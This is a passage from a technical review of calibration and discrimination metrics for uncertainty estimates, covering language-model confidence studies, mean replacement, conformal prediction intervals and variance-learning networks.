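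AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, does detect the problem. It compares every correct answer with every wrong one and counts how often the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. For $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong answers,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\{c_i > c_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\{c_i = c_j\}\Big]$$

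where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the confidences. If the confidence never changes, every pair is a tie and AUROC is exactly 0.5, which is chance level.

| Confidence in the 95% group / 45% group | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 / 0.45 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Calibration and discrimination can therefore fail separately. The model that outputs 0.70 and 0.20 is badly calibrated, but it separates the groups as well as the model that outputs the true rates. A model that always outputs 0.99 fails on both measures. Real models show the patterns in all four rows.

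In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in a simulation. They assigned each of 100,000 questions its own chance of a correct answer, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and generated ten answers to each. An estimator that always output 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00, an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.25. One that output each question's true chance had an ECE of 0.01, an AUROC of 0.83 and a Brier score of 0.17.

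A third estimator stated 1 with probability equal to the question's chance of success, and 0 otherwise. Its AUROC of 0.67 was better than the constant's, but its Brier score of 0.33 was worse. The better choice between the two depends on whether the user can recalibrate the estimates. Changing the third estimator's 0s to 1/3 and its 1s to 2/3 would lower its Brier score to 0.22, while no recalibration can improve the constant.

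### Replacing every confidence with the average accuracy

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, turned the constant into a recalibration method to show how well it scores. Their "mean replacement" measures a classifier's accuracy on held-out data and uses that number as the confidence of every new prediction. The predicted class stays the same, and the other classes share the remaining probability equally. (The paper's introduction describes the constant as the mean confidence, but the method uses the mean accuracy.)

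They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using a vision transformer, a common type of neural network for images. They fitted each recalibration method on 10,000 photographs and tested it on 40,000 others. All values in the table are multiplied by 100.

| Recalibration method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14 | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
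| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | infinite | 24.13 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | infinite | 27.17 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

Temperature scaling, the standard method, divides the network's raw scores by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities. Mean replacement had an ECE 14 times lower than temperature scaling. Two other calibration measures also gave exactly 0.18 for mean replacement, because with a single confidence value all three equal the difference between that value and the test accuracy. A difference of 0.18 percentage points between two random samples of this size could easily arise by chance.

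Mean replacement made the forecasts worse on both log loss and the Brier score. A reader who saw only the accuracy and the ECE would conclude that it was the best method, because it did not reduce accuracy and almost eliminated the calibration error.

The log loss more than doubled, but this overstates the harm from constant confidence. After mean replacement, a misclassified photograph's true category gets a probability of 0.149/999, or about 0.00015, so the log loss for that photograph is 8.8. These errors account for 1.31 of the total 1.45. Much of that loss comes from treating the other 999 categories as equally likely, although the original network often has a good second guess. A variant that kept the network's relative probabilities for the other categories would probably have a much lower log loss, and its ECE would still be 0.18. Chidambaram and Ge mention that one could handle the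 other probabilities more cleverly.

They point out that AUROC would also detect mean replacement, but they prefer proper scores of the full forecast because these take little compute and evaluate every class's probability, not just that of the predicted class.

### The calibration–sharpness diagram

The usual picture of a classifier's calibration is a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. It shows a constant, calibrated confidence as a single point on the diagonal, where a perfect classifier's points would also be. Chidambaram and Ge therefore add two elements. One is a density curve that shows how often the classifier uses each confidence level. The other is a band around the accuracy curve, whose width at confidence $p$ is

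$$\rho(p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss of the full forecast} \,\big|\, \text{confidence} = p\big]}_{\text{all of the loss}} - \underbrace{d\big(\text{accuracy at } p,\; p\big)}_{\text{calibration part}}$$

If the loss is the Brier score, $d$ is the squared difference between accuracy and confidence, so the band is the part of the loss that miscalibrated confidence doesn't explain. This part is called the sharpness gap, and it has been proved never to be negative. For mean replacement, the calibration part is practically zero, so the band at the single confidence value of 0.85 is about 0.275 wide, which is the whole Brier score.

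The diagram also helps to compare less extreme methods. On a reliability diagram, isotonic regression looked better calibrated than histogram binning at confidences around 0.2 and between 0.5 and 0.9. The density curve showed that the difference around 0.2 hardly mattered, because histogram binning almost never produced such confidences. The bands showed that histogram binning, which uses only a few distinct confidence values, also had larger sharpness gaps than isotonic regression, a disadvantage that was not visible on the reliability diagram.

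The band includes errors that no classifier could avoid, such as those on ambiguous photographs, so a wide band doesn't prove that the classifier is faulty. Its width is most informative for comparing methods on the same data.

Chidambaram and Ge recommend choosing one proper score and reporting both its total and its calibration part. The ordinary ECE isn't the calibration part of any score of the type they consider, because it averages absolute differences. Averaging squared differences instead gives the calibration part of the Brier score.

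Their criticism of earlier papers is that many report little besides accuracy and ECE. They name several influential examples:

- The 2017 study by Guo and colleagues that drew attention to overconfidence in modern neural networks focused on ECE in its main text and left the log loss to an appendix.
- A large reassessment by Minderer and colleagues in 2021 concentrated on the relationship between accuracy and ECE.
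- A 2019 paper on Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images, reported only accuracy, ECE and a related measure of overconfidence.
- Two papers on ensembles, from 2020 and 2021, and two early studies of language models, both from 2020, reported only accuracy and ECE or its variants.

Chidambaram and Ge argue that readers could not have detected a trivial method from the numbers these papers published. They don't claim that any of the papers used one, and they note that later work has confirmed many of the findings.

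More recent work on classifiers often reports more than calibration. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) report log loss, prediction set size and AUROC for ensembles of text classifiers. They warn that calibration on average can hide overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs and underconfidence on familiar ones.

### Language models: confidences near the average accuracy

Researchers get a confidence estimate from a language model in four main ways. They can ask the model to state one, read the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, or sample several answers and measure how often they agree. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness or consistency from the model's internal activations.

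*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among ten samples and a probe. It tested five small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions and mathematics problems. All three signals were available for 842 test questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly.

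| Signal | ECE | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Ranking the methods by ECE reverses their ranking by resolution and by Brier score. Agreement among samples had almost twice the calibration error of stated confidence, but also twice the resolution. In Murphy's decomposition, its reliability term was 0.006 worse and its resolution was 0.032 better, so it had the better Brier score.

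Ghosh and colleagues had decided in advance to rank the signals by ECE. On the larger pool of test questions, where each signal covered a different subset, the ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043. Chance could explain the difference between the best and worst, so the three signals would have seemed interchangeable if judged by ECE alone.

They attribute the low ECE of stated confidence to its clustering near the base rate, the overall share of correct answers. The 842 questions came from ten combinations of model and task, and in nine of these the stated confidence never exceeded 0.50 after recalibration. Stated confidence still varied somewhat. A constant confidence of 28% would have had a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improved on that score by about 15%, and agreement among samples improved on it by about 28%.

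The confidence of about 28% is a result of the recalibration. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. For the comparison in the table, Ghosh and colleagues used a different question, which offered five phrases from "certain" to "no idea". They assigned each phrase a fixed probability, then recalibrated the results separately for each combination of model and task.

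If a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence, recalibration can at best replace that confidence with the model's accuracy, which has almost the same effect as mean replacement. The low ECE is therefore evidence that the recalibration worked, but it doesn't show that these models can express their uncertainty.

Even the resolution of 0.032 may overstate how useful the confidence values are. Each model and task was recalibrated separately, so the recalibrated values also reflect which tasks are hard for each model. Recalibration raised the correlation between stated confidence and the probe from 0.09 to 0.83, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute mostly to differences in difficulty between the combinations of model and task. Some of the resolution probably has the same source, and that part would not help a user choose between two answers by one model on one task.

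The wording of the question also made a large difference. Confidences stated as numbers had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with those stated using the five phrases. The 7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) used almost only the two extreme phrases, and Ghosh and colleagues excluded its stated confidence.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) found a similar effect of recalibration in somewhat larger models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. In the African languages, the models' probabilities for their answers had an ECE of 0.43. Recalibrating them with a logistic curve fitted for each model and language lowered the ECE to about 0.05.

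But recalibration didn't make the models more usable. Grimbly calculated what share of questions a model could answer, starting with its most confident answers, without exceeding its error rate in English. The share was about 7.5% before and after recalibration, while a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 51%. For stated confidence, recalibration lowered the ECE to 0.04, but the AUROC stayed near chance. A user who saw only the recalibrated ECE would trust these confidences, although they hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

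### Language models: confidences near certainty

A nearly constant confidence can still be miscalibrated. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,500 difficult factual questions and sampled 16 answers to each. They compared three kinds of confidence: the model's stated probability of being correct, the probability it gave to the word "true" when asked whether its answer was true, and the share of sampled answers that agreed.

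They measured calibration with the root-mean-square calibration error (RMSCE), which squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root.

| Confidence | RMSCE (lower is better) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.251 | 0.825 |

The first two signals were almost always close to 1, whether or not the answer was correct. Both had poor calibration and discrimination, like the model that always states 0.99. If every confidence is close to 1, the RMSCE is roughly the error rate, so the RMSCE of the stated confidences implies that only about a fifth of the answers were correct.

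Matta and colleagues also write that calibration error rewards this kind of saturation, but in their own figures for these questions, the saturated signals had by far the worst calibration error. Saturation did improve results on some of their tests of logical consistency. For example, the confidence in a two-step answer should equal the product of the confidences in its steps, and this is nearly true whenever all three confidences are close to 1.

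A model that always states 98% confidence would have a calibration error of 0.78 on questions it answers correctly 20% of the time and zero on questions it answers correctly 98% of the time, though its confidence would be equally uninformative on both. Calibration error can therefore improve between two tests, or between two generations of a model on the same test, simply because accuracy has risen to match an unchanged confidence.

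Michael, BenShushan, Bien and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that commercially available models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. One would expect this pattern if confidence varies less than accuracy does. On a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks, the two errors would cancel in the average, as they do for estimator A.

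### The same ranking with different calibration

Conversely, signals can be equally good at discrimination but differ in calibration. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. For each of 3,020 forecasts, they compared the model's stated probability with the estimate of a probe trained to predict whether the forecast would turn out correct.

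The AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe's ECE was 0.044 and that of the stated probabilities was 0.093. Forecasts stated at about 0.93 were correct 70% of the time, and those stated at about 0.75 were correct 44% of the time.

The stated probabilities were thus too high but ranked the forecasts usefully, so a user who wants to discard the least reliable forecasts would do about equally well with either signal. Someone who bets on the forecasts needs accurate probabilities, but could probably correct most of the error by recalibrating the stated ones on past results, which would leave the AUROC unchanged. In Grimbly's African-language tests, recalibration also corrected most of the calibration error, but the ranking of the answers remained poor.

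In a test on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues found that the signal with the best AUROC did not have the best ECE. The probe had the highest AUROC, 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative. Recalibrated stated confidence had the lowest ECE, 0.125 against the probe's 0.143.

Further training can also move calibration and discrimination in opposite directions, although studies disagree about which improves. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 model variants with up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Instruction tuning generally improved discrimination but worsened calibration when they measured confidence by answer probabilities or by agreement among samples. It generally improved the calibration of stated confidence.

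Matta and colleagues report the reverse for agreement among samples. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, further training on human feedback improved the RMSCE from 0.365 to 0.325 but lowered the AUROC from 0.591 to 0.498. They tested only one pair of models on 200 questions, so the result from 23 variants deserves more weight, at least for multiple-choice questions. In both studies, reporting only calibration error would have misrepresented the effect of training.

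### AUROC depends on the mix of questions

AUROC also has a weakness, which is that the same model gets a higher score on a test that mixes very easy and very hard questions than on a test of uniform difficulty. The model that states 0.95 and 0.45 has an AUROC of 0.80 over both groups of questions, but only 0.5 within each group, where its confidence never changes.

Grimbly measured the size of this effect. The AUROC of the answer probabilities was 0.82 on all the English questions but 0.54 on the hardest tenth. In the African languages, it was 0.60. Restricting English to hard questions until its accuracy matched the African accuracy almost removed the difference. When Grimbly instead compared questions that were equally hard in English, between 54% and 91% of the difference remained. Accuracy was still lower in the African languages in that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the remaining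 difference is due to worse confidence estimates.

A model may also achieve a good AUROC just by recognising hard questions. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, the estimator with an AUROC of 0.83 gave all ten answers to a question the same confidence, so it couldn't help a user choose among them. They propose testing separately whether the confidence changes when the meaning of the answer does. They tested ten estimation methods on 11 language models, and the methods often failed to give different confidences to answers with different meanings.

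### What benchmarks and laboratories report

Prominent evaluations still often use calibration error on its own. According to Matta and colleagues, it is a central measure in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions published in *Nature* in January 2026. They add that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a model from 2023, helped make calibration the standard criterion by reporting that training on human feedback had worsened the model's calibration.

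ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, made the Brier score their main measure. They asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions and had each model state its confidence. They also define the ECE and the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but no separate measure of discrimination such as AUROC.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best Brier score among the models, at 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 but answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with Gemini's 82.7%. A constant confidence equal to the volunteer's accuracy would have scored $0.705 \times 0.295 = 0.208$, and one equal to Gemini's accuracy would have scored 0.143. Compared with these constants, the volunteer's actual confidences reduced the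 Brier score by about half and Gemini's by 28%. The volunteer nearly matched Gemini's score despite lower accuracy by better judging which answers were doubtful.

The benchmark's reference point has the same problem. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a score of 0.1875, which someone would get by guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Five of the 15 models did worse. But a model with 70% accuracy and a perfectly calibrated constant confidence would also do worse, scoring 0.21, so a model can score above 0.1875 without being miscalibrated. No calibrated forecaster can score above 0.25, so the worst score, 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, does show miscalibration.

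The plots show how confidences are distributed for the two extremes, Claude Opus 4.6 and Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its accuracy rose with its confidence. Almost all of Flash-Lite's confidences were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Such a plot makes a constant confidence easy to spot, but comparing 15 models is easier with a single number for each.

Several research papers from 2026 do pair calibration error with discrimination:

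| Study | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Finlay and colleagues | ECE | AUROC |
| Ghosh and colleagues | ECE, reliability | Resolution |
| Grimbly | ECE | AUROC, share of questions answerable |
| Matta and colleagues | RMSCE | AUROC |
| Sarfati and colleagues | ECE | AUROC |
| Terranova and colleagues | ECE | AUROC |

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) at Cohere Labs train models to state a confidence both before and after reasoning about a question. They report the Brier score alongside the ECE, which they warn can mislead on its own. For their 7-billion-parameter model, the method had the best ECE, Brier score and AUROC on the main mathematics benchmark. For a 30-billion-parameter model, it had the best ECE, but they describe its Brier score and AUROC only as competitive. The two results would have looked equally strong if they had reported only the ECE.

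Finlay and colleagues also keep a reward for correct answers during training, because a model can earn a high calibration reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence. Likewise, in evaluation, a model that gets every question wrong and always states 0% confidence has an ECE of zero and a perfect Brier score for its confidence. Chidambaram and Ge criticise a 2023 study of stated confidence in language models for using such a score, which measures only the confidence in the chosen answer. They recommend scoring the probabilities of all possible answers instead. This works for multiple-choice questions, but open questions have no fixed list of answers, so their evaluation has to include accuracy alongside the score.

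Papers also differ in what they mean by "calibration". *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), a study of 20 models on six benchmarks, uses the word for how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, which most other papers call discrimination. By that definition, the constant 70% estimate has no calibration, and the model that outputs 0.70 and 0.20 is as well calibrated as the one that outputs the true rates.

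## What produces constant uncertainty, and what prevents it?

Some methods produce a constant uncertainty because they describe the noise with a single number. Others can vary the uncertainty, but training or recalibration removes the variation or makes it uninformative.

### One number for all the noise

Most regression models learn by minimising squared error, which yields a predicted mean but no uncertainty. The simplest way to add one is to assume Gaussian noise with the same $\sigma$ for every input and choose the $\sigma$ with the best log score. If MSE is the mean squared error, the average log score is

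$$\frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{\text{MSE}}{2\sigma^2}$$

which is lowest at $\sigma^2 = \text{MSE}$. In the running example this gives $\sqrt{5}$, so the procedure produces estimator A.

Split conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it also gives every case the same width. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe it in steps that, for 90% intervals, amount to the following:

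1. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit a model $\hat\mu$ to the training set.
3. Compute the absolute error $|y - \hat\mu(x)|$ of each calibration case.
4. Find $Q$, roughly the 90% quantile of these errors, and give each new case the interval $\hat\mu(x) \pm Q$.

With 1,000 calibration cases, $Q$ is the 901st smallest error. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks. The interval therefore contains the outcome with probability at least 901/1,001, or just over 90%. This holds for any noise distribution and any model, however bad.

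In the running example, $Q$ is 3.85, which gives the same 90% intervals as the recalibrated A. These intervals cover nearly all the easy cases but only 80% of the hard ones. More data would make the estimate of $Q$ more precise but would not close this gap. *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Fadnavis, 2026) proves that the gap in coverage between low-noise and high-noise regions does not depend on the sample size.

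### Conformal intervals with varying widths

In 2008 Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed dividing each error by an estimate of how difficult the case is. A second model $\hat\sigma(x)$ learns to predict the size of the errors from the training set. The calibration step then uses the scaled errors

$$\frac{|y - \hat\mu(x)|}{\hat\sigma(x)}$$

and the interval for a new case is $\hat\mu(x) \pm \hat\sigma(x)\,Q$. If $\hat\sigma$ is 1 for easy cases and 3 for hard ones, the scaled errors have the same distribution in both groups and $Q$ is 1.64. The intervals are then the same as B's and cover 90% of each group.

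However, the guarantee still applies only to average coverage, and it holds even if $\hat\sigma$ is pure noise. With estimator C's coin tosses, average coverage is still 90%, but the intervals cover only 62% of the hard cases for which the coin gave the smaller value. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) warns that if $\sigma(x)$ is wrong, local coverage suffers, while the calibration step keeps the overall coverage correct.

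Romano and colleagues point out two more weaknesses of scaled intervals. When the noise is constant, they are wider than the plain ones, presumably because estimating $\hat\sigma$ adds variability. Also, $\hat\sigma$ is fitted to errors on the training set, which the model has already minimised. A large neural network may fit its training data almost perfectly, and the few errors that remain are a poor guide to which new cases will be difficult.

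Adding a constant $\gamma$ to $\hat\sigma(x)$, a common stabilising trick, makes the widths more alike. Romano and colleagues found that $\gamma = 1$ worked considerably better than $\gamma = 0$ in their experiments. In the running example, $\gamma = 1$ would change the scales from 1 and 3 to 2 and 4, so hard cases would get intervals only twice as wide as easy ones.

Their own method, conformalized quantile regression (CQR), avoids training errors altogether. It starts by fitting two models on the training set, one for the 5% quantile of the outcome and one for the 95% quantile. Each minimises the pinball loss. For a predicted quantile $\hat y$ at level $\alpha$, this is

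$$\max\big\{\alpha\,(y-\hat y),\;\;(\alpha-1)\,(y-\hat y)\big\}$$

At the 95% level, each unit of error adds 19 times as much loss when the outcome is above the prediction as when it is below. The expected loss is therefore lowest when 5% of outcomes are above the prediction.

The two quantiles form a provisional interval from $\hat q_{\text{lo}}(x)$ to $\hat q_{\text{hi}}(x)$, whose width can depend on the input. For every calibration case, CQR then computes

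$$E = \max\{\hat q_{\text{lo}}(x) - y,\;\; y - \hat q_{\text{hi}}(x)\}$$

CQR measures the distance by which each outcome missed its interval, using a negative number if the outcome was inside. It then takes roughly the 90% quantile of these values and moves both ends of every interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if the quantile is negative.

The correction guarantees 90% coverage on average, but because it is the same for every input, it can leave the wrong coverage within each group. Suppose both provisional intervals are 20% too narrow, at ±1.32 for the easy cases and ±3.95 for the hard ones. CQR would add about 0.53 to each side, giving ±1.85 and ±4.48, which cover 94% of the easy cases and 86% of the hard ones. Multiplying both intervals by the same factor would have corrected this particular fault. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the right coverage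 for each input.

Romano and colleagues compared the three kinds of interval on 11 datasets, after rescaling the outcomes to an average size of 1. Every method in their table had average coverage between 89.9% and 90.3%.

| Underlying model | Constant width | Scaled errors | CQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forests | 2.24 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Neural networks | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.40 |

CQR's intervals were more than a third narrower than the constant ones. Some of this gain probably comes from placing intervals off-centre when outcomes are skewed, as counts of blog or Facebook comments usually are, rather than from separating easy cases from hard ones. Quantile networks without the correction step covered only 88.5% of outcomes, even though they trained on more data.

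Researchers have since looked for better measures of difficulty, or ones that take less computation. *Robust and Scalable Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Hu, Musielewicz and colleagues, 2022) uses the distance between a new molecule and the training data in the network's representation, which requires no retraining. Fadnavis's 2026 method uses leverage, a standard statistical measure of how unusual a case's inputs are. It needs no second model and keeps the guarantee of average coverage, but it can only correct the widths if the noise is related to leverage, so it would not help if easy and hard cases had equally typical inputs.

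Both older approaches remain in use. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) presents CQR as the solution to the fixed width of split conformal intervals. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) instead scales the errors, using cross-fitting, which usually means that each error comes from a model that was not trained on that case. That would avoid relying on training errors, which are too small.

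### Networks that learn the variance

A neural network can also learn $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ together by minimising the log score. This has been standard practice for years, but *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) showed that it can fail badly on an easy problem.

In one experiment, the data followed a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and constant noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A network trained with squared error learned the curve in about 100,000 updates. A network trained with the log score had still not learned part of the curve after 10 million updates, and it reported high uncertainty there.

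The reason is in the gradient, which determines how strongly each case changes the predicted mean:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{LogS}}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu(x) - y}{\sigma^2(x)}$$

At first the network finds roughly the best straight line, and $\sigma$ grows to match the errors. Then it starts to fit one part of the curve, and $\sigma$ shrinks there. Once $\sigma$ matches the size of the error everywhere, the gradient is about 1 divided by the error. A point with an error of 0.01 then has about 30 times as much influence as a point with an error of 0.3, so the network keeps refining the parts it already fits well and makes little progress on the rest.

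Giving less weight to noisy cases is sensible if the noise is real, as it is for the hard cases in the running example. But the network also gives less weight to cases that it has fitted badly, even if they aren't noisy. In a simulation of a sliding object, Seitzer and colleagues found that the cases to which their network assigned high uncertainty were the most important, because they captured how objects interact.

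A calibration test would not reveal this. The model predicts the mean poorly in the neglected region, but its stated uncertainty matches the large errors there, so it can pass even the variance test at each level of $\sigma$.

Their remedy, called β-NLL, multiplies each case's loss by a power of its own variance:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = \mathbb{E}\left[\big\lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}(x)\big\rfloor\left(\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}\right)\right]$$

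The brackets $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ mean that the factor is treated as a constant during training, so the network can't lower its loss by shrinking it. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary log score, and $\beta = 1$ trains the mean as squared error would. B's standard deviation is 1 on easy cases and 3 on hard ones, so an error on an easy case counts nine times as much as an equal error on a hard case when $\beta = 0$, three times as much when $\beta = 0.5$, and the same when $\beta = 1$.

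Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with $\beta = 0.5$. On the sliding-object task, this value cut the root mean square error from 0.019 to 0.006 and improved the log score. But when they estimated depth from photographs, it slightly reduced the prediction error and made the log score clearly worse.

They suspect that many practitioners settle for a constant variance mainly because training with the log score is difficult. They did not test this, but their results on 12 standard regression datasets make it plausible. Plain squared-error training was the most accurate method, or statistically tied for most accurate, on all 12 datasets, compared with 5 for the ordinary log score and 7 for β-NLL with $\beta = 0.5$. Someone who cares mainly about accurate predictions therefore still has a reason to train with squared error and add a constant variance afterwards.

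In 2026, researchers still train networks with this kind of loss, but some no longer rely on the resulting variance alone. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* scales conformal intervals by the $\sigma(x)$ from such a network, so average coverage is correct even if the Gaussian assumption is wrong.

A practical alternative is to train the mean with squared error first, then fit $\sigma(x)$ to errors on held-out data. A poor variance estimate then can't damage the mean predictions, and held-out errors don't have the bias of training errors.

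### Recalibration that flattens the uncertainty

Recalibration can keep, reduce or increase the variation in a model's uncertainty. Suppose an estimator ranks the cases perfectly but is overconfident, stating variances of 0.5 for easy cases and 1.5 for hard ones. The table shows four ways to raise its mean stated variance to the mean squared error of 5.

| Recalibration | Easy | Hard | $C_v$ | ENCE |
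|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Multiply everything by 2 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One factor for each of two bins | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Replace everything with the overall error | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by 2, then move variances halfway to their mean | 1.73 | 2.65 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Three of the four methods give an ENCE of zero, but one of those three removes all the information about which cases are difficult. Replacing every value with the overall error is the regression counterpart of mean replacement. Coarse binning also removes the differences within a bin if it gives every case in that bin the same value.

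Moving the uncertainty estimates towards their mean keeps the cases in the same order, so selective prediction works as well as before. But weights for combining measurements and limits for fault detection would be wrong.

Multiplying all uncertainties by a single factor is the safest way to preserve their variation, but it corrects them only on average. Pernot examined predicted energies for 10,000 QM9 molecules before any recalibration. The mean squared z-score was 0.31, so the uncertainties were about 1.8 times too large overall. The z-scores also grew with the stated uncertainty, so after scaling by a single factor, the small uncertainties would still be too large and the large ones too small. These uncertainties varied too little, so a good recalibration would have to increase their $C_v$.

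Binwise variance scaling, a method by Frenkel and Goldberger, can do this. It sorts the cases by stated uncertainty, divides them into bins and multiplies the uncertainties in each bin by that bin's root mean square z-score. Pernot's paper prints the inverse of this factor, which would make the error worse. Because the method multiplies the uncertainties instead of replacing them, those within a bin can still differ.

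The number of bins is a compromise. Using one bin is the same as using a single factor, while using one bin per case would make every uncertainty equal to the actual error, which is useless for new cases. On the QM9 data, Pernot found that 20 to 40 bins were best for consistency but that matching isotonic regression on adaptivity took at least 50, so no number of bins achieved both.

Chung and colleagues in 2021, and Kuleshov and Deshpande in 2022, proposed methods that optimise calibration and sharpness together. Whether such an objective discourages a constant depends on its measure of sharpness. If it uses the mean variance, A and B tie at 5 once both are calibrated. The log score is better in this respect. Pernot writes its average for Gaussian forecasts as

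$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\langle z^2\rangle + \langle\ln\sigma^2\rangle + \ln 2\pi\Big)$$

where the angle brackets are averages over all cases. The first term measures average calibration and is 1 for both A and B. The second measures sharpness, and it is 1.61 for A but only 1.10 for B. Among estimators with the same mean variance, the mean of $\ln\sigma^2$ is highest when $\sigma$ is constant, so this objective penalises a constant unless the noise is constant too.

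Binning by stated uncertainty barely improved adaptivity, even when Pernot chose the bin factors for that purpose. This is understandable, because two molecules with the same stated uncertainty always get the same correction, however different they are. Binning by molecular mass instead gave worse results overall, although with 80 bins the scores on the data used for fitting improved.

### Reinforcement learning and clustered confidence

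Language models that state their confidence in words or numbers tend to use only a few high values. Wang and colleagues tested three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) on a large set of mathematics problems, sampling ten answers to each. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and the models gave mostly high values to wrong answers too.

Reinforcement learning, which samples a model's responses and makes those with higher rewards more likely, ought to correct this if the reward depends on calibration. One method, RLCR, uses the reward

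$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the best policy is to state the true probability of being correct.

During training with RLCR and two similar methods, ECE improved from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC worsened from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The models learned to lower their confidence overall without learning which answers were wrong.

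Wang and colleagues explain this with a proposition about how the model chooses a confidence. Suppose it can state the values $c_1, \dots, c_K$ and does so with probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$. If $p$ is the true probability that the answer is correct, the expected reward for stating $c_i$ is

$$u_i = -\big[p(1-p) + (c_i - p)^2\big]$$

leaving out the part that depends only on the answer. Each $\pi_i$ comes from an internal score $\eta_i$, and the gradient for that score is

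$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $J$ is the average reward over all the values. Because of the factor $\pi_i$, a value that the model rarely states gets only a weak push, even if it is the best one.

Suppose the model answers a question correctly 45% of the time. It gives a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.45, the correct value, in the remaining 1%. The gradient for 0.45 is then about 0.0025, whereas it would be 0.0625, or 25 times as large, if the model used the two values equally often. Sampling makes this worse, because training compares eight responses to each question and 92% of such groups would have no response with a confidence of 0.45. Those groups would provide no evidence that a lower confidence gets a higher reward.

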